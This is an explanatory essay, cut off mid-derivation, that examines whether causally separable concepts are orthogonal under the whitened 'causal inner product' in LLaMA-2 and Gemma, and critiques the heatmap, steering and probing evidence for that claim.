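# Are separable concepts orthogonal under the causal inner product? Tests in LLaMA and Gemma models

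## Concept directions, whitening and the causal inner product

The causal inner product is a way of measuring angles between concepts inside a large language model. It comes from research on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a high-level concept (such as French versus English, or female versus male) corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024; first posted November 2023) proposed that concepts that can vary independently of each other should be at right angles under a suitable inner product, which can be estimated from the model's own vocabulary. The paper reported nearly right angles between such concepts in LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, and in Gemma, a family of open models from Google DeepMind. Critics replied that unrelated vectors in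 a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

### How a model scores the next token

A language model reads a text x and gives a probability to every token y that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one: LLaMA-2 has a single token for "king" but splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess". By its final layer the model has turned the text into a list of d numbers, the context vector λ(x), which Park and colleagues call the embedding. For each token it also stores a list of d numbers, the unembedding vector γ(y). The probabilities follow from the dot products of the two:

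P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The sign ∝ means that the model divides by the total over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one, which gives the softmax formula. LLaMA-2-7B has 32,000 unembedding vectors in d = 4,096 dimensions. Gemma-2B has 256,128 in d = 2,048, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024).

For any two tokens the division by the total cancels, which leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

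So the difference between two unembedding vectors determines how the odds between two words depend on the context. Everything below concerns such differences, and only at the final layer, because the softmax formula applies only there. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) warns against applying the theory to intermediate layers, where much practical work on steering models takes place.

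### Concepts as directions

"King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair, meaning two words that differ only in one concept, here male/female. "Man" and "woman" form another. If the model has a concept direction for male/female, then γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) are positive multiples of one common vector. In a real model the differences scatter around that direction, so Park and colleagues use the mean difference over all their pairs as the concept direction. Reversing the pairs from male ⇒ female to female ⇒ male changes the direction's sign.

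Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible in the output. English/French and male/female pass this test, since all four cells have a word in them:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| male | king | roi |
| female | queen | reine |

English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian are not separable, because a word cannot take the French value of one and the Russian value of the other. Separability depends only on words and their meanings, so we can determine it before examining the model and then test claims about how the model represents separable concepts.

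A concept also has a direction on the side of the context vectors, called its steering direction. Suppose we add a vector s to λ(x). The log odds of "queen" over "king" then change by s·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), and those of "roi" over "king" by s·(γ(roi) − γ(king)). If s raises the odds of the female word without changing the odds between languages, it must have a positive dot product with the male/female direction and a zero dot product with the English/French direction. More generally, a steering direction for a concept has a positive dot product with that concept's direction and a zero dot product with the direction of every concept causally separable from it. The softmax formula gives these zeros a definite meaning because each dot product is between a context-side vector and an unembedding-side one. It does not do the same for the angle between two concept directions, which are both on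 the unembedding side.

### Why training leaves the angles open

Take any invertible d × d matrix A and any fixed vector β. Replace γ(y) by γ′(y) = Aγ(y) + β, and replace λ(x) by λ′(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Then

λ′(x)·γ′(y) = λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹Aγ(y) + λ′(x)·β = λ(x)·γ(y) + λ′(x)·β.

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the model divides by the total, and the probabilities don't change.

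The training objective depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, so it has the same value for the old and new vectors. The angles between the vectors, however, may be very different. For any two vectors that are not parallel, some choice of A makes them perpendicular and another makes them point in almost the same direction.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) states the converse. If two models have the same dimension d and identical predictions, and if in one of them the context vectors and the differences between unembedding vectors each span all d dimensions, then the two models differ by an invertible linear map of this kind. The choice of A is therefore the only ambiguity. An invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel, so the model's predictions determine whether the male/female pairs share a direction, but whether that direction is perpendicular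 to the English/French direction also depends on which inner product is used.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, applied an invertible map to its hidden vectors and undid the map in the next layer. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and the average overlap between a vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after was only 0.72.

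This does not make the ordinary angles in a trained model random, because the starting point and the optimiser influence which solution training reaches. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed cosines in regularised linear models with closed-form solutions. In some of these models the cosines are not unique, and in others the form of regularisation controls them. An ordinary cosine may therefore carry information about meaning, but the model's predictions alone do not guarantee that it does.

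### The definition

An inner product on the space of unembedding differences has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix. With M = I it is the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as any inner product for which

⟨c_W, c_Z⟩ = 0

whenever W and Z are causally separable concepts with directions c_W and c_Z.

Separable concepts are therefore orthogonal under a causal inner product by definition, so no experiment could discover that they are. The definition is also easy to satisfy when there are few concepts. Given any d or fewer linearly independent directions, one can construct an M that makes them all mutually orthogonal by using them as coordinate axes and adding more axes where needed. This is easy for 27 concept directions in 4,096 dimensions, and one could do the same for 27 linearly independent directions that have no meaning.

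The definition connects the two kinds of vector. Under a causal inner product, the vector Mc_W has a positive dot product with c_W and a zero dot product with every separable c_Z. These are exactly the conditions a steering direction must meet, and if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, they determine the direction up to length. So one could compute a steering vector from pairs of words, which are easy to collect. Computing one directly requires pairs of prompts that differ in only one concept, which are hard to find.

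Park and colleagues looked for an M that could be computed from the vocabulary without reference to any concept. The alternative was to measure many concept directions and solve for the M that makes all separable pairs orthogonal. They considered this infeasible because it needs too many concepts and each direction is hard to estimate well. It would also have made the orthogonality circular, since M would have been chosen to produce it.

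### Theorem 3.4, step by step

They start from the observation that someone who learns a randomly drawn word is French learns very little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let s_W be the steering direction for concept W, so that s_W·γ(y) measures how strongly token y is associated with one value of the concept. They assume that, for y drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, these scores are independent for two causally separable concepts. The proof needs only that the scores are uncorrelated.

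The theorem also assumes that a causal inner product exists, defined by an unknown matrix M, and that there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions c₁, …, c_d form a basis of the space. The columns of the matrix C are these directions, each scaled to length one under M.

1. The columns are orthogonal under M and have length one, so CᵀMC = I. Rearranging gives M⁻¹ = CCᵀ.
2. The steering direction for concept i is Mcᵢ. Uncorrelated scores mean that cᵢᵀM Cov(γ) Mcⱼ = 0 for any two different concepts i and j, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, each token counting equally. Hence CᵀM Cov(γ) MC is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹.
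3. From step 1, CᵀM = C⁻¹. Substituting this into step 2 and inverting both sides gives Cᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ C = D.
4. The entries of D can be any positive numbers. Setting D = I turns step 3 into Cov(γ) = CCᵀ, which by step 1 equals M⁻¹. Therefore M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

The estimated causal inner product is accordingly ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

The orthogonality conditions leave D undetermined. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d − 1)/2 + d independent entries, and requiring d directions to be orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions. The remaining d numbers, one for each concept, are the diagonal entries of D.

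### Whitening, and an example in two dimensions

The same calculation has a more familiar description. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which a cloud of vectors has mean zero and the identity matrix as its covariance. For the unembedding vectors it is

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ).

The mean cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from another's. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes, the ordinary dot product between whitened vectors equals the causal inner product between the original ones. One can therefore whiten the vocabulary once and then use Euclidean geometry.

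Suppose that d = 2 and the unembedding vectors have covariance diag(100, 1), so they spread more along the first axis than the second. Let two concept directions be (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their dot product is 100 − 1 = 99 and each has squared length 101, so their ordinary cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, the standard deviation along that axis, and leaves the second unchanged. The directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.

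In the original coordinates, both directions had a large component along an axis on which all words differ a lot, and that shared component hid the component in which they are opposed. Whitening can also move directions away from a right angle. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in the original coordinates, but after whitening they become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), with a cosine of −0.98.

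Whitening also removes the ambiguity due to A. If γ becomes Aγ + β, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and

(Au)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Av) = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

The factors of A cancel, so two models related by such a map have the same whitened angles. This is a good reason to prefer whitened cosines to ordinary ones, regardless of one's view of causal separability, but it doesn't show that they measure separability. Cain describes whitening as one choice of coordinates. The factors of A would also cancel if the covariance matrix gave some words more weight than others, but the angles would be different.

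### What is definition, what is assumption, what is convenience

The causal inner product is defined as one that makes separable concepts orthogonal. The existence of d mutually separable concepts that span the space is a strong assumption. For LLaMA-2-7B, it requires 4,096 concepts that can each vary independently of all the others, and nobody has listed close to that many.

The most important assumption is that the scores are uncorrelated, because it is the only link between the meaning of words and the covariance matrix. How plausible it is depends on the uniform draw from the vocabulary. Park and colleagues chose this draw deliberately, because separable concepts may well be correlated in ordinary text for reasons unrelated to whether they can be varied separately. But the vocabulary contains fragments like "prin" and "cess" along with whole words, and a uniform draw gives a rare token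 the same weight as "the". Yokoi (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, observed that most whitening methods implicitly treat all words as equally frequent, and found that weighting them by their real frequency improved performance on language tasks. This shows that the choice of weights affects results, though not that frequency weights would separate concepts better. In the two-dimensional example, if a different weighting shrank the covariance to diag(25, 1), the whitened cosine between (10, 1) and (10, −1) would be 0.6 instead of 0.

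Park and colleagues did check the assumption in LLaMA-2, by plotting the scores of all 32,000 tokens for pairs of concepts. The scores were uncorrelated for separable concepts and correlated for inseparable ones. Yet they had computed each steering direction as Cov(γ)⁻¹c, and with that formula the covariance of two scores is

c_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹ c_Z = c_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ c_Z,

which is the whitened inner product itself. The check cannot come out differently from the measurement of the angles, so it adds no independent support.

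Park and colleagues choose D = I for convenience and say they have no principle for preferring it. The choice doesn't affect the zero cosines predicted between basis concepts, because step 3 makes their directions orthogonal under Cov(γ)⁻¹ whatever the diagonal of D. It does affect lengths, and angles between directions that mix several basis concepts. Take (10, 1) and (10, −1) as the basis concepts in the example, and consider their sum, (20, 0), and their difference, (0, 2). With D = I, the sum and the difference are orthogonal. With D = diag(1, 1/4), which the theorem also allows, (10, −1) is twice as long as (10, 1), and the cosine between the sum and the difference is −0.6. The exact size of a nonzero cosine between related concepts therefore depends partly on the choice of D.

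Some of the same researchers have since moved away from a single fixed inner product. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that two context vectors should count as close when they lead to similar predictions, and that the resulting geometry is not flat. Near a given context vector λ, Cov(γ) is replaced by Cov[γ | λ], which weights each token by its probability in that context and so changes from one text to the next. The two matrices coincide at λ = 0, where the softmax gives every token the same probability, so using the causal inner product amounts to applying the geometry at that point everywhere. The paper also points out that log odds are not probabilities, so a steering vector can leave the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged while both words lose probability to others.

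We can compute Cov(γ)⁻¹ from a model's vocabulary without naming any concepts. If the assumptions hold well enough, separable concepts should be orthogonal under it. The definition doesn't guarantee this, but we can test it by measurement, and in LLaMA-2 most of the cosines were close to zero.

### The chance level

The natural standard for "close to zero" is the cosine between two unrelated directions. Let u be a fixed unit vector in d dimensions and v a random unit vector, with every direction equally likely. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that u lies along the first one, the cosine between u and v is v₁, the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so v₁² averages 1/d. Since v₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative, the cosine averages zero, and its typical size, measured as a root mean square, is 1/√d.

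| Model | d | Chance level 1/√d | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4,096 | 0.016 | 89.1° |
| Gemma-2B | 2,048 | 0.022 | 88.7° |

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proved that in high dimensions the angles between random directions follow a normal distribution around 90 degrees, with a spread that shrinks as 1/√d. About 95 per cent of cosines between random directions therefore fall within 0.03 of zero for LLaMA-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and within 0.045 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048. The paper also derived a formula for the most extreme angle in a collection. For 27 random directions, which make 351 pairs, this formula gives a largest absolute cosine of roughly 0.05 in LLaMA-2-7B and 0.07 in Gemma-2B.

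Unembedding vectors do not point in all directions equally, and before whitening the figure for unrelated words can be much higher. Let a cloud of vectors have mean zero and a covariance matrix with eigenvalues e₁, …, e_d, which are the variances along its principal axes. For two independent draws, the squared dot product averages e₁² + … + e_d², and the squared length of each averages e₁ + … + e_d. The typical cosine is then approximately

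√(e₁² + … + e_d²) / (e₁ + … + e_d).

With eigenvalues 100 and 1, this is 0.99. Its smallest possible value is 1/√d, which occurs when all the eigenvalues are equal. Whitening makes them equal, so it lowers the typical cosine between unrelated vocabulary vectors to the minimum possible in d dimensions, whatever the vectors encode. This arithmetic is the starting point for the objection, summarised by Lee and colleagues, that even random concepts come out nearly orthogonal in high dimensions.

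A whitened cosine of 0.02 between English/French and male/female in LLaMA-2-7B is therefore what the theory predicts, but two arbitrary directions would give a similar value. A large cosine could have refuted the theory, but this small one supports it only weakly. Cosines well above 1/√d are more informative. They count against the estimate when the concepts are separable, and show that the whitened space has kept some trace of meaning when the concepts are not.

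## The first test: 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, 2023–2024

Park and colleagues tested their inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text was 90 per cent English. They computed each concept's direction as the mean difference over its counterfactual pairs, then scaled it to length one under the estimated causal inner product. The inner product of two directions is therefore the cosine of the angle between them after whitening.

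| Type of concept | Number | Example pair | Pairs per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb inflections | 6 | accept, accepts | 27–47 |
| Words formed from verbs | 4 | begin, beginner | 6–14 |
| Adjective forms | 4 | bad, worse | 5–19 |
| Plural, gender, possessive | 3 | album, albums | 4–63 |
| Size, colour, part, capital city | 4 | Austria, Vienna | 13–21 |
| Capitalisation | 1 | always, Always | 34 |
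| Word frequency | 1 | bad, terrible | 32 |
| Language | 4 | April, avril | 22–46 |

The paper attributes 22 of these concepts to the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a collection of word pairs for testing analogies. The other five are the four language pairs and word frequency. But according to the appendix, only 18 concepts use pairs from BATS. ChatGPT-4 generated the pairs for eight others, including capitalisation and all the language concepts, and the pairs for country⇒capital came from a separate list of world capitals.

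Park and colleagues dropped every pair in which either word takes more than one token. That left 641 pairs, with a median of 21 per concept. Five concepts have fewer than ten pairs, and pronoun⇒possessive has only four. Even a word with its own token can be ambiguous. The token "est", French for "east", is also a piece of "estuary" and "estrogen", so one vector represents all of these uses. Park and colleagues say this adds a lot of noise that they could not remove.

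Most of the 27 concepts concern grammar or vocabulary. None concerns sentiment or topic, which *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples of concepts, along with tense and plurality.

### Do the pairs share a direction?

The angle between two concepts means little unless each concept has a direction. To check that each one does, Park and colleagues projected the difference between the words in each pair, such as γ(accepts) − γ(accept), onto the direction for that pair's concept. For comparison, they projected the differences between 100,000 random word pairs onto the same direction.

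For each pair, they estimated the direction from all the other pairs. Otherwise the test would be partly circular. Suppose four differences have equal lengths and nothing in common, so they are mutually perpendicular. Each still has a cosine of 1/√4 = 0.5 with their mean, because it makes up a quarter of that mean.

For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lay clearly further along the concept's direction than the random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs like "bus" and "seats". Park and colleagues conclude that this concept has no linear representation, which is plausible because a seat is not related to a bus in the way a page is related to a book. They still included thing⇒part in the later comparison of angles. If its mean difference is only an average of unrelated vectors, a near-zero cosine between it and another concept cannot be due to separability.

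Random word pairs are an easy baseline to beat. Swapping the second words of two held-out pairs, (accept, accepts) and (add, adds), gives (accept, adds) and (add, accepts), but the average projection doesn't change, because it is still the average for the second words minus the average for the first. So a high average shows that third-person verbs as a group are displaced from base verbs along a direction that carries over to new verbs, but not that "accept" and "accepts" differ in the same way as "add" and "adds". Showing that would require comparing the spread of the projections, or the cosines, with those of mismatched pairs.

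Still, this is real evidence that most of the concepts have directions. It is no evidence about the angles between them.

### The heatmap

Park and colleagues computed the absolute inner product for all 351 pairs of the 27 directions and displayed the values as a heatmap. Most were near zero. The larger values formed blocks along the diagonal, where related concepts are next to each other. The first ten concepts all involve verbs, and the last four involve languages. In a December 2023 talk, Park and colleagues gave the inner product of male⇒female and English⇒French as "≈ 0" and that of English⇒French and French⇒Spanish as "≫ 0".

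Within the language block, English⇒French had large inner products with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, but was nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish, which does not involve French. This fits the theory, but concepts that share a language may also share words, which can produce a large inner product regardless of what the model has learned.

The capitalisation direction, lower⇒upper, had a noticeable inner product with every language concept except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises all nouns and English has its own rules. I think the word lists explain the pattern more directly.

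The paper's examples for these concepts are (April, avril), (ami, Freund), (Arbeit, trabajo) and (année, año). All except the French–Spanish pair differ in capitalisation as well as language. The first three are therefore not clean counterfactual pairs, and averaging such pairs mixes some of the capitalisation direction into the language direction.

If this explanation is right, French⇒German should have a positive inner product with lower⇒upper, and German⇒Spanish a negative one. The heatmap shows only absolute values, so it cannot confirm this. The explanation also came after the result. Capitalisation and language look separable by the paper's definition, since one can write "ami", "Ami", "freund" and "Freund", and in that case the theory predicted an inner product of zero. If German spelling rules make them inseparable, someone should have said so before looking at the angles.

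The entries near zero raise a similar difficulty. The theory predicts zeros only for separable concepts, and many of the 351 pairs are not separable. The paper does not list which pairs count as separable, but its November 2023 version gives verb tense and noun number as an example of inseparable concepts, because they do not apply to the same type of word. By that standard, none of the six verb inflections is separable from noun⇒plural, country⇒capital, adj⇒comparative or adj⇒superlative, which makes at least 24 inseparable pairs. In 4,096 dimensions, chance is enough to explain a near-zero entry for any of these pairs.

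The 2023 version also included a heatmap for an "arbitrary" inner product, which showed no semantic structure at all. This was a weaker control than it sounds. Park and colleagues set M = AᵀA, where every entry of A was the absolute value of a normally distributed random number. All the entries of A are therefore positive, with an average of √(2/π) ≈ 0.8, and on average

M ≈ d [(2/π) 11ᵀ + (1 − 2/π) I],

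where 1 is the vector whose coordinates all equal one. The first term gives enormous weight to a single axis, the sum of a vector's coordinates. Under this M, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.4, compared with 0.016 under the ordinary dot product. The comparison shows that a badly lopsided inner product hides the structure, which most other inner products might not do.

### What a colour scale to 1.0 can show

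The heatmap's colour scale runs up to 1.0, and the paper gives no table of the values. The largest cosine expected among 27 random directions is about 0.05, a twentieth of that scale. Entries of 0.002, 0.016 (the chance level) and 0.05 would therefore look much the same.

These differences matter because all the entries that support the theory are in this range. If separable concepts had cosines of 0.05 on average, they would be systematically related, and the estimated inner product would be slightly but definitely wrong. Cosines around 0.016 would be indistinguishable from those of arbitrary directions. Cosines well below 0.016 would be the most impressive result, since chance alone would not produce them. A histogram of the values for separable pairs, next to one for random directions, could have shown which case holds.

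However, noise in the estimated directions makes the last result hard to obtain. Suppose that, after whitening, the difference for a single pair of words has a cosine r with the true concept direction and is otherwise random. The mean of n such differences then has a cosine of about

a = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

with the true direction. For two concepts, the measured cosine is approximately the true cosine multiplied by both values of a, plus a random error of up to about 1/√d. So even if the true cosine is exactly zero, the measured one will usually be near the chance level, unless the directions are estimated very precisely.

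The same noise makes concepts look more orthogonal than they are, especially when the word lists are short. If r = 0.2, for example, a is 0.56 with the 11 pairs for male⇒female and 0.81 with the 46 pairs for English⇒French. A true cosine of 0.1 between these concepts would then show up as about 0.045. For two concepts with four and five pairs, the smallest numbers on the list, it would shrink to 0.016, which is the chance level.

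The blocks don't have this problem. Their values are large enough to see on the colour scale, and noise would have made them smaller, so they are good evidence that those directions are systematically related.

### Steering from "king" to "queen"

Park and colleagues also used the concept directions to change the model's predictions. They asked ChatGPT-4 for prompts that should be followed by "king", and kept 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most likely next word, among them "Long live the" and "The lion is the". They added αs to each prompt's context vector λ(x), where s = Cov(γ)⁻¹c is the steering direction computed from the concept direction c, and α went up to 0.4. They then recorded the log odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king".

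The results were as predicted. Steering along male⇒female raised the odds of "queen" and left those of "King" roughly unchanged. Steering along lower⇒upper raised the odds of "King" and left those of "queen" roughly unchanged. Steering along French⇒Spanish had little effect on either.

Consider what this measures. Adding αs to λ(x) changes the log odds of a word b against a word a by

α s·(γ(b) − γ(a)) = α cᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ (γ(b) − γ(a)) = α ⟨c, γ(b) − γ(a)⟩,

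where the brackets denote the estimated causal inner product. The change in an off-target log odds is thus α times the inner product of the concept direction with that word pair. Averaged over all the pairs for another concept, it is α times the corresponding heatmap entry (with its sign), times the length of that concept's mean difference. Anyone who knows the inner products can work out the result of the steering test without running the model.

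Steering changes the log odds by exactly the same amount for every prompt, even though prompts such as "Long live the" and "The lion is the" start from different odds. The 15 prompts therefore amount to one measurement. The change is also proportional to α for any added vector, so the straight lines in the plots are not evidence for the theory.

The on-target effect is not new either. For "queen" and "king" with the male⇒female direction, the inner product in the formula is the kind of projection that Park and colleagues had already plotted for each pair, except that they left that pair out when estimating the direction. If the projection is 15, then α = 0.4 raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 6, which multiplies the odds by about 400.

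One can also calculate how much steering along an arbitrary direction would change the log odds of an off-target pair. After whitening, the unembedding vectors have variance 1 along every direction, so the difference between two randomly drawn tokens has variance 2. Its inner product with a fixed direction of length one therefore has a typical size of √2, and steering with α = 0.4 typically changes the log odds by 0.4 × √2 ≈ 0.57. This change is small on plots whose axes run from about −10 to 10, so even a direction with no meaning would seem to leave the log odds of "King" against "king" almost unchanged.

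The lists of most likely words are slightly more informative because they cover the whole vocabulary. For "Long live the", the top word changed from "king" to "Queen" at α = 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2. By 0.3, "king" had left the top five, which now included "lady", "woman" and "women". So a direction estimated from 11 pairs raises the probability of a range of female words, as a concept direction should. The results were less clean for the paper's other example, "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a". The top word at α = 0.2 was "her", which is female but ungrammatical, and at 0.3 and 0.4 it was "woman", with "queen" second. The steering vector was strong enough to override some of what the model had computed about the sentence.

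### The scores of 32,000 tokens

The check on the assumption of uncorrelated scores has the same weakness as the steering test, because the covariance of two concepts' scores is the causal inner product of their directions, as shown earlier. Park and colleagues scaled each direction to length one, so each score has variance 1 and the covariance equals the correlation. Each heatmap entry is therefore the absolute value of the correlation coefficient in the scatter plot for the same two concepts.

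The plot for male⇒female and English⇒French has a point for each of the 32,000 tokens. Cov(γ) is computed from the same tokens, so the equality is exact and would hold for any two vectors in place of the concept directions. The plot could still show a dependence that correlation misses, such as a curve. The 2023 version described the scores as independent, while the final version describes them only as uncorrelated.

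In 2023 Park and colleagues also plotted scores computed from the concept directions themselves, c·γ(y), to show that independence is not common. This comparison could be expected to make whitening look good. The covariance of those scores is c_Wᵀ Cov(γ) c_Z, which uses the covariance matrix where the causal inner product uses its inverse, so axes on which all tokens vary a lot count for even more than under the ordinary dot product. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where whitening reduced the cosine from 0.98 to 0, these scores would have a correlation of 0.9998.

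### Probing with Wikipedia text

The probing test uses new data. Park and colleagues took 218 passages from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia, each of random length and ending just before a word from a bilingual dictionary, such as "musique" or "música". They then computed the dot product of each passage's context vector with the French⇒Spanish direction. If the direction works as a probe, the dot product should be negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones.

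The French⇒Spanish direction separated the two languages, and the male⇒female direction did not. The arithmetic didn't guarantee this, because the context vectors come from running the model on real text, and neither the covariance matrix nor the word pairs determine them. The test could have failed if, for instance, the French⇒Spanish direction had captured some peculiarity of the 35 word pairs used to compute it.

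Success is not very surprising, though. The dot product of λ(x) with γ(música) − γ(musique) is the log odds of the Spanish word against the French one, and a competent language model will favour Spanish words in a Spanish text. The test also shows that the average of such differences over a few dozen word pairs is good enough to reveal this preference in other text.

The probe also doesn't depend on the choice of inner product, because it takes dot products only between context vectors and unembedding differences. It would work equally well if the causal inner product described the model poorly, so its success is not evidence for whitening.

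The failure of male⇒female to separate the languages is more relevant to orthogonality. Let δ be the mean context vector of the Spanish passages minus that of the French ones. The two results suggest that δ has a clearly positive dot product with the French⇒Spanish direction and a small one with male⇒female, as a steering direction for French⇒Spanish should. Here the evidence for the small value comes from text, not from Cov(γ). Measuring whether δ is parallel to Cov(γ)⁻¹c would directly test the proposed link between the two kinds of vector, but the passages are not ideal for this because French and Spanish Wikipedia may differ in subject matter as well as language. A random direction would probably not have separated the passages either, so the small value may be due to chance.

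Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, reused the 27 concepts for a larger probing experiment in LLaMA-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models. They used the models' representations of input words and listed many more pairs than Park and colleagues did (158 instead of 15 for country⇒capital, for example), presumably because words of several tokens were no obstacle. For each concept, they computed a difference vector from the pairs and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sides. They then scaled the difference vectors and the classifiers' weight vectors to length one and took the dot product of each difference vector with each weight vector. The resulting matrix was close to the identity matrix, which means that each classifier's weight vector pointed in nearly the same direction as its own concept's difference vector and was nearly orthogonal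 to the others.

This extends the finding to the context side and to other models, but a similar result would be expected by chance here too. When there are far fewer examples than dimensions, the weights of a classifier trained on random vectors point almost exactly along the difference between the two class means. For 27 unrelated sets of random vectors, those differences would be nearly perpendicular to one another, so the product would again be close to the identity matrix.

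## Whitened and ordinary angles compared in LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2B, 2024

The ordinary dot product, which needs no covariance matrix, is a fairer comparison than the lopsided "arbitrary" inner product. If separable concepts are already perpendicular in a model's own coordinates, whitening adds little. In an appendix to the 2024 version of their paper, Park and colleagues drew heatmaps of the same 27 concepts under the whitened and ordinary inner products. Whitening gave the expected pattern in both LLaMA-2-7B and Gemma-2B. The ordinary dot product did almost as well in LLaMA-2 but failed in Gemma-2B.

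### Two changes in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues were surprised to find that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. They pointed out two places where whitening made a difference.

The direction for frequent⇒infrequent, with pairs like "bad" and "terrible", had large ordinary inner products with many concepts that seem separable from it, and whitening made these much smaller. The ordinary inner products were probably large because frequency also varies within the other word lists. "Acceptable" is rarer than "accept", and French words are rarer than English ones in training text that is 90 per cent English. Yokoi notes that word vectors tend to cluster by frequency, so many mean differences probably have a component along an axis on which the whole vocabulary varies a lot, and whitening shrinks that axis.

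English⇒French had large whitened inner products with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, but its ordinary dot products with them were low.

Simple geometry predicts the whitened pattern. Let E, F, G and S be the average vectors for the four languages, and suppose that any two of them are a distance of 1 apart. Since G − E is the sum of F − E and G − F,

1 = 1 + 1 + 2 (F − E)·(G − F),

so the cosine between English⇒French and French⇒German is −0.5. By a similar calculation, the cosine between English⇒French and German⇒Spanish is 0. In the ordinary coordinates, a large difference between English and all the other languages could hide this. For example, take the directions (10, 1) and (0, −1), where the first axis separates English from the rest and has a standard deviation of 10. Their ordinary cosine is −0.10. Whitening turns the first direction into (1, 1), and the cosine becomes −0.71.

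This is better evidence for whitening than another near-zero entry would be, because whitening does not generally bring unrelated directions closer together. It is not conclusive, because the lists may share French words, and whitening could amplify the effect of those shared words by giving more weight to the details of individual words.

### The failure in Gemma-2B

In Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues found that the ordinary dot product did not capture meaning, while the whitened one still did. They suggested that the origin of the space may be meaningful in Gemma because the model has tied vectors, using the same vector for a token in the input and output. LLaMA-2 stores two separate vectors for each token.

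A meaningful origin cannot explain the result by itself, because concept directions are differences between unembedding vectors and don't change when the origin moves. Tying the input and unembedding vectors could still matter. In LLaMA-2, one can apply a linear map to the unembedding vectors and undo it on the context vectors without changing any prediction. In Gemma, the same map would also change every input vector, so the layers in between would have to compensate. An axis with a large variance might therefore be useful for processing input, whatever its role in the output. Comparing these two models cannot isolate the effect of tying, because they also differ in dimension, training data and vocabulary size.

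Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, found a similar contrast in the newer Gemma 2-2B. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a small number of features, on the model's unembedding vectors. With whitened vectors, the features for "Queen" included one for "king" and another for words like "lady" and "woman". Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning. The comparison was qualitative and used examples the researchers chose. It supports whitening vectors before looking for features, but it does not test whether separable concepts are orthogonal. An autoencoder that minimises ordinary squared error will concentrate on the axes with the largest variance, so it might well do poorly without whitening even if the theory of causal separability were wrong.

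### How gradient descent could make ordinary angles meaningful

Park and colleagues conjectured that the starting values or some implicit effect of training gave LLaMA-2's unembedding vectors a nearly isotropic covariance, with similar variance in every direction. If Cov(γ) were exactly a multiple of the identity matrix, whitening would only rescale the space without changing any angles.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proposed a different mechanism in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. Victor Veitch is an author of both papers. In Jiang and colleagues' simplified model of language, every token has a yes or no value for each concept, and a context settles some of these values and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female.

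Suppose that gender and language are independent in the training data. Let λ₀ be the vector for a context that leaves both open, and λ₁ the vector for the same context once the language is known. Learning the language does not change the odds of "queen" against "king", so a model with the correct odds must satisfy

(λ₁ − λ₀)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = 0.

This makes a context-side direction for language perpendicular to the unembedding-side direction for gender. Their product is zero, as in the conditions for a steering direction, and computing it requires no choice of inner product.

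The second step is to show that training aligns the two sides. Let u be the context-side difference for a concept and v the unembedding-side difference for the same concept. When the model has to learn that some continuations are impossible, part of its loss behaves like ℓ = exp(−u·v). A gradient-descent step of size η replaces u by u + ηℓv, and v by v + ηℓu. Adding and subtracting these gives

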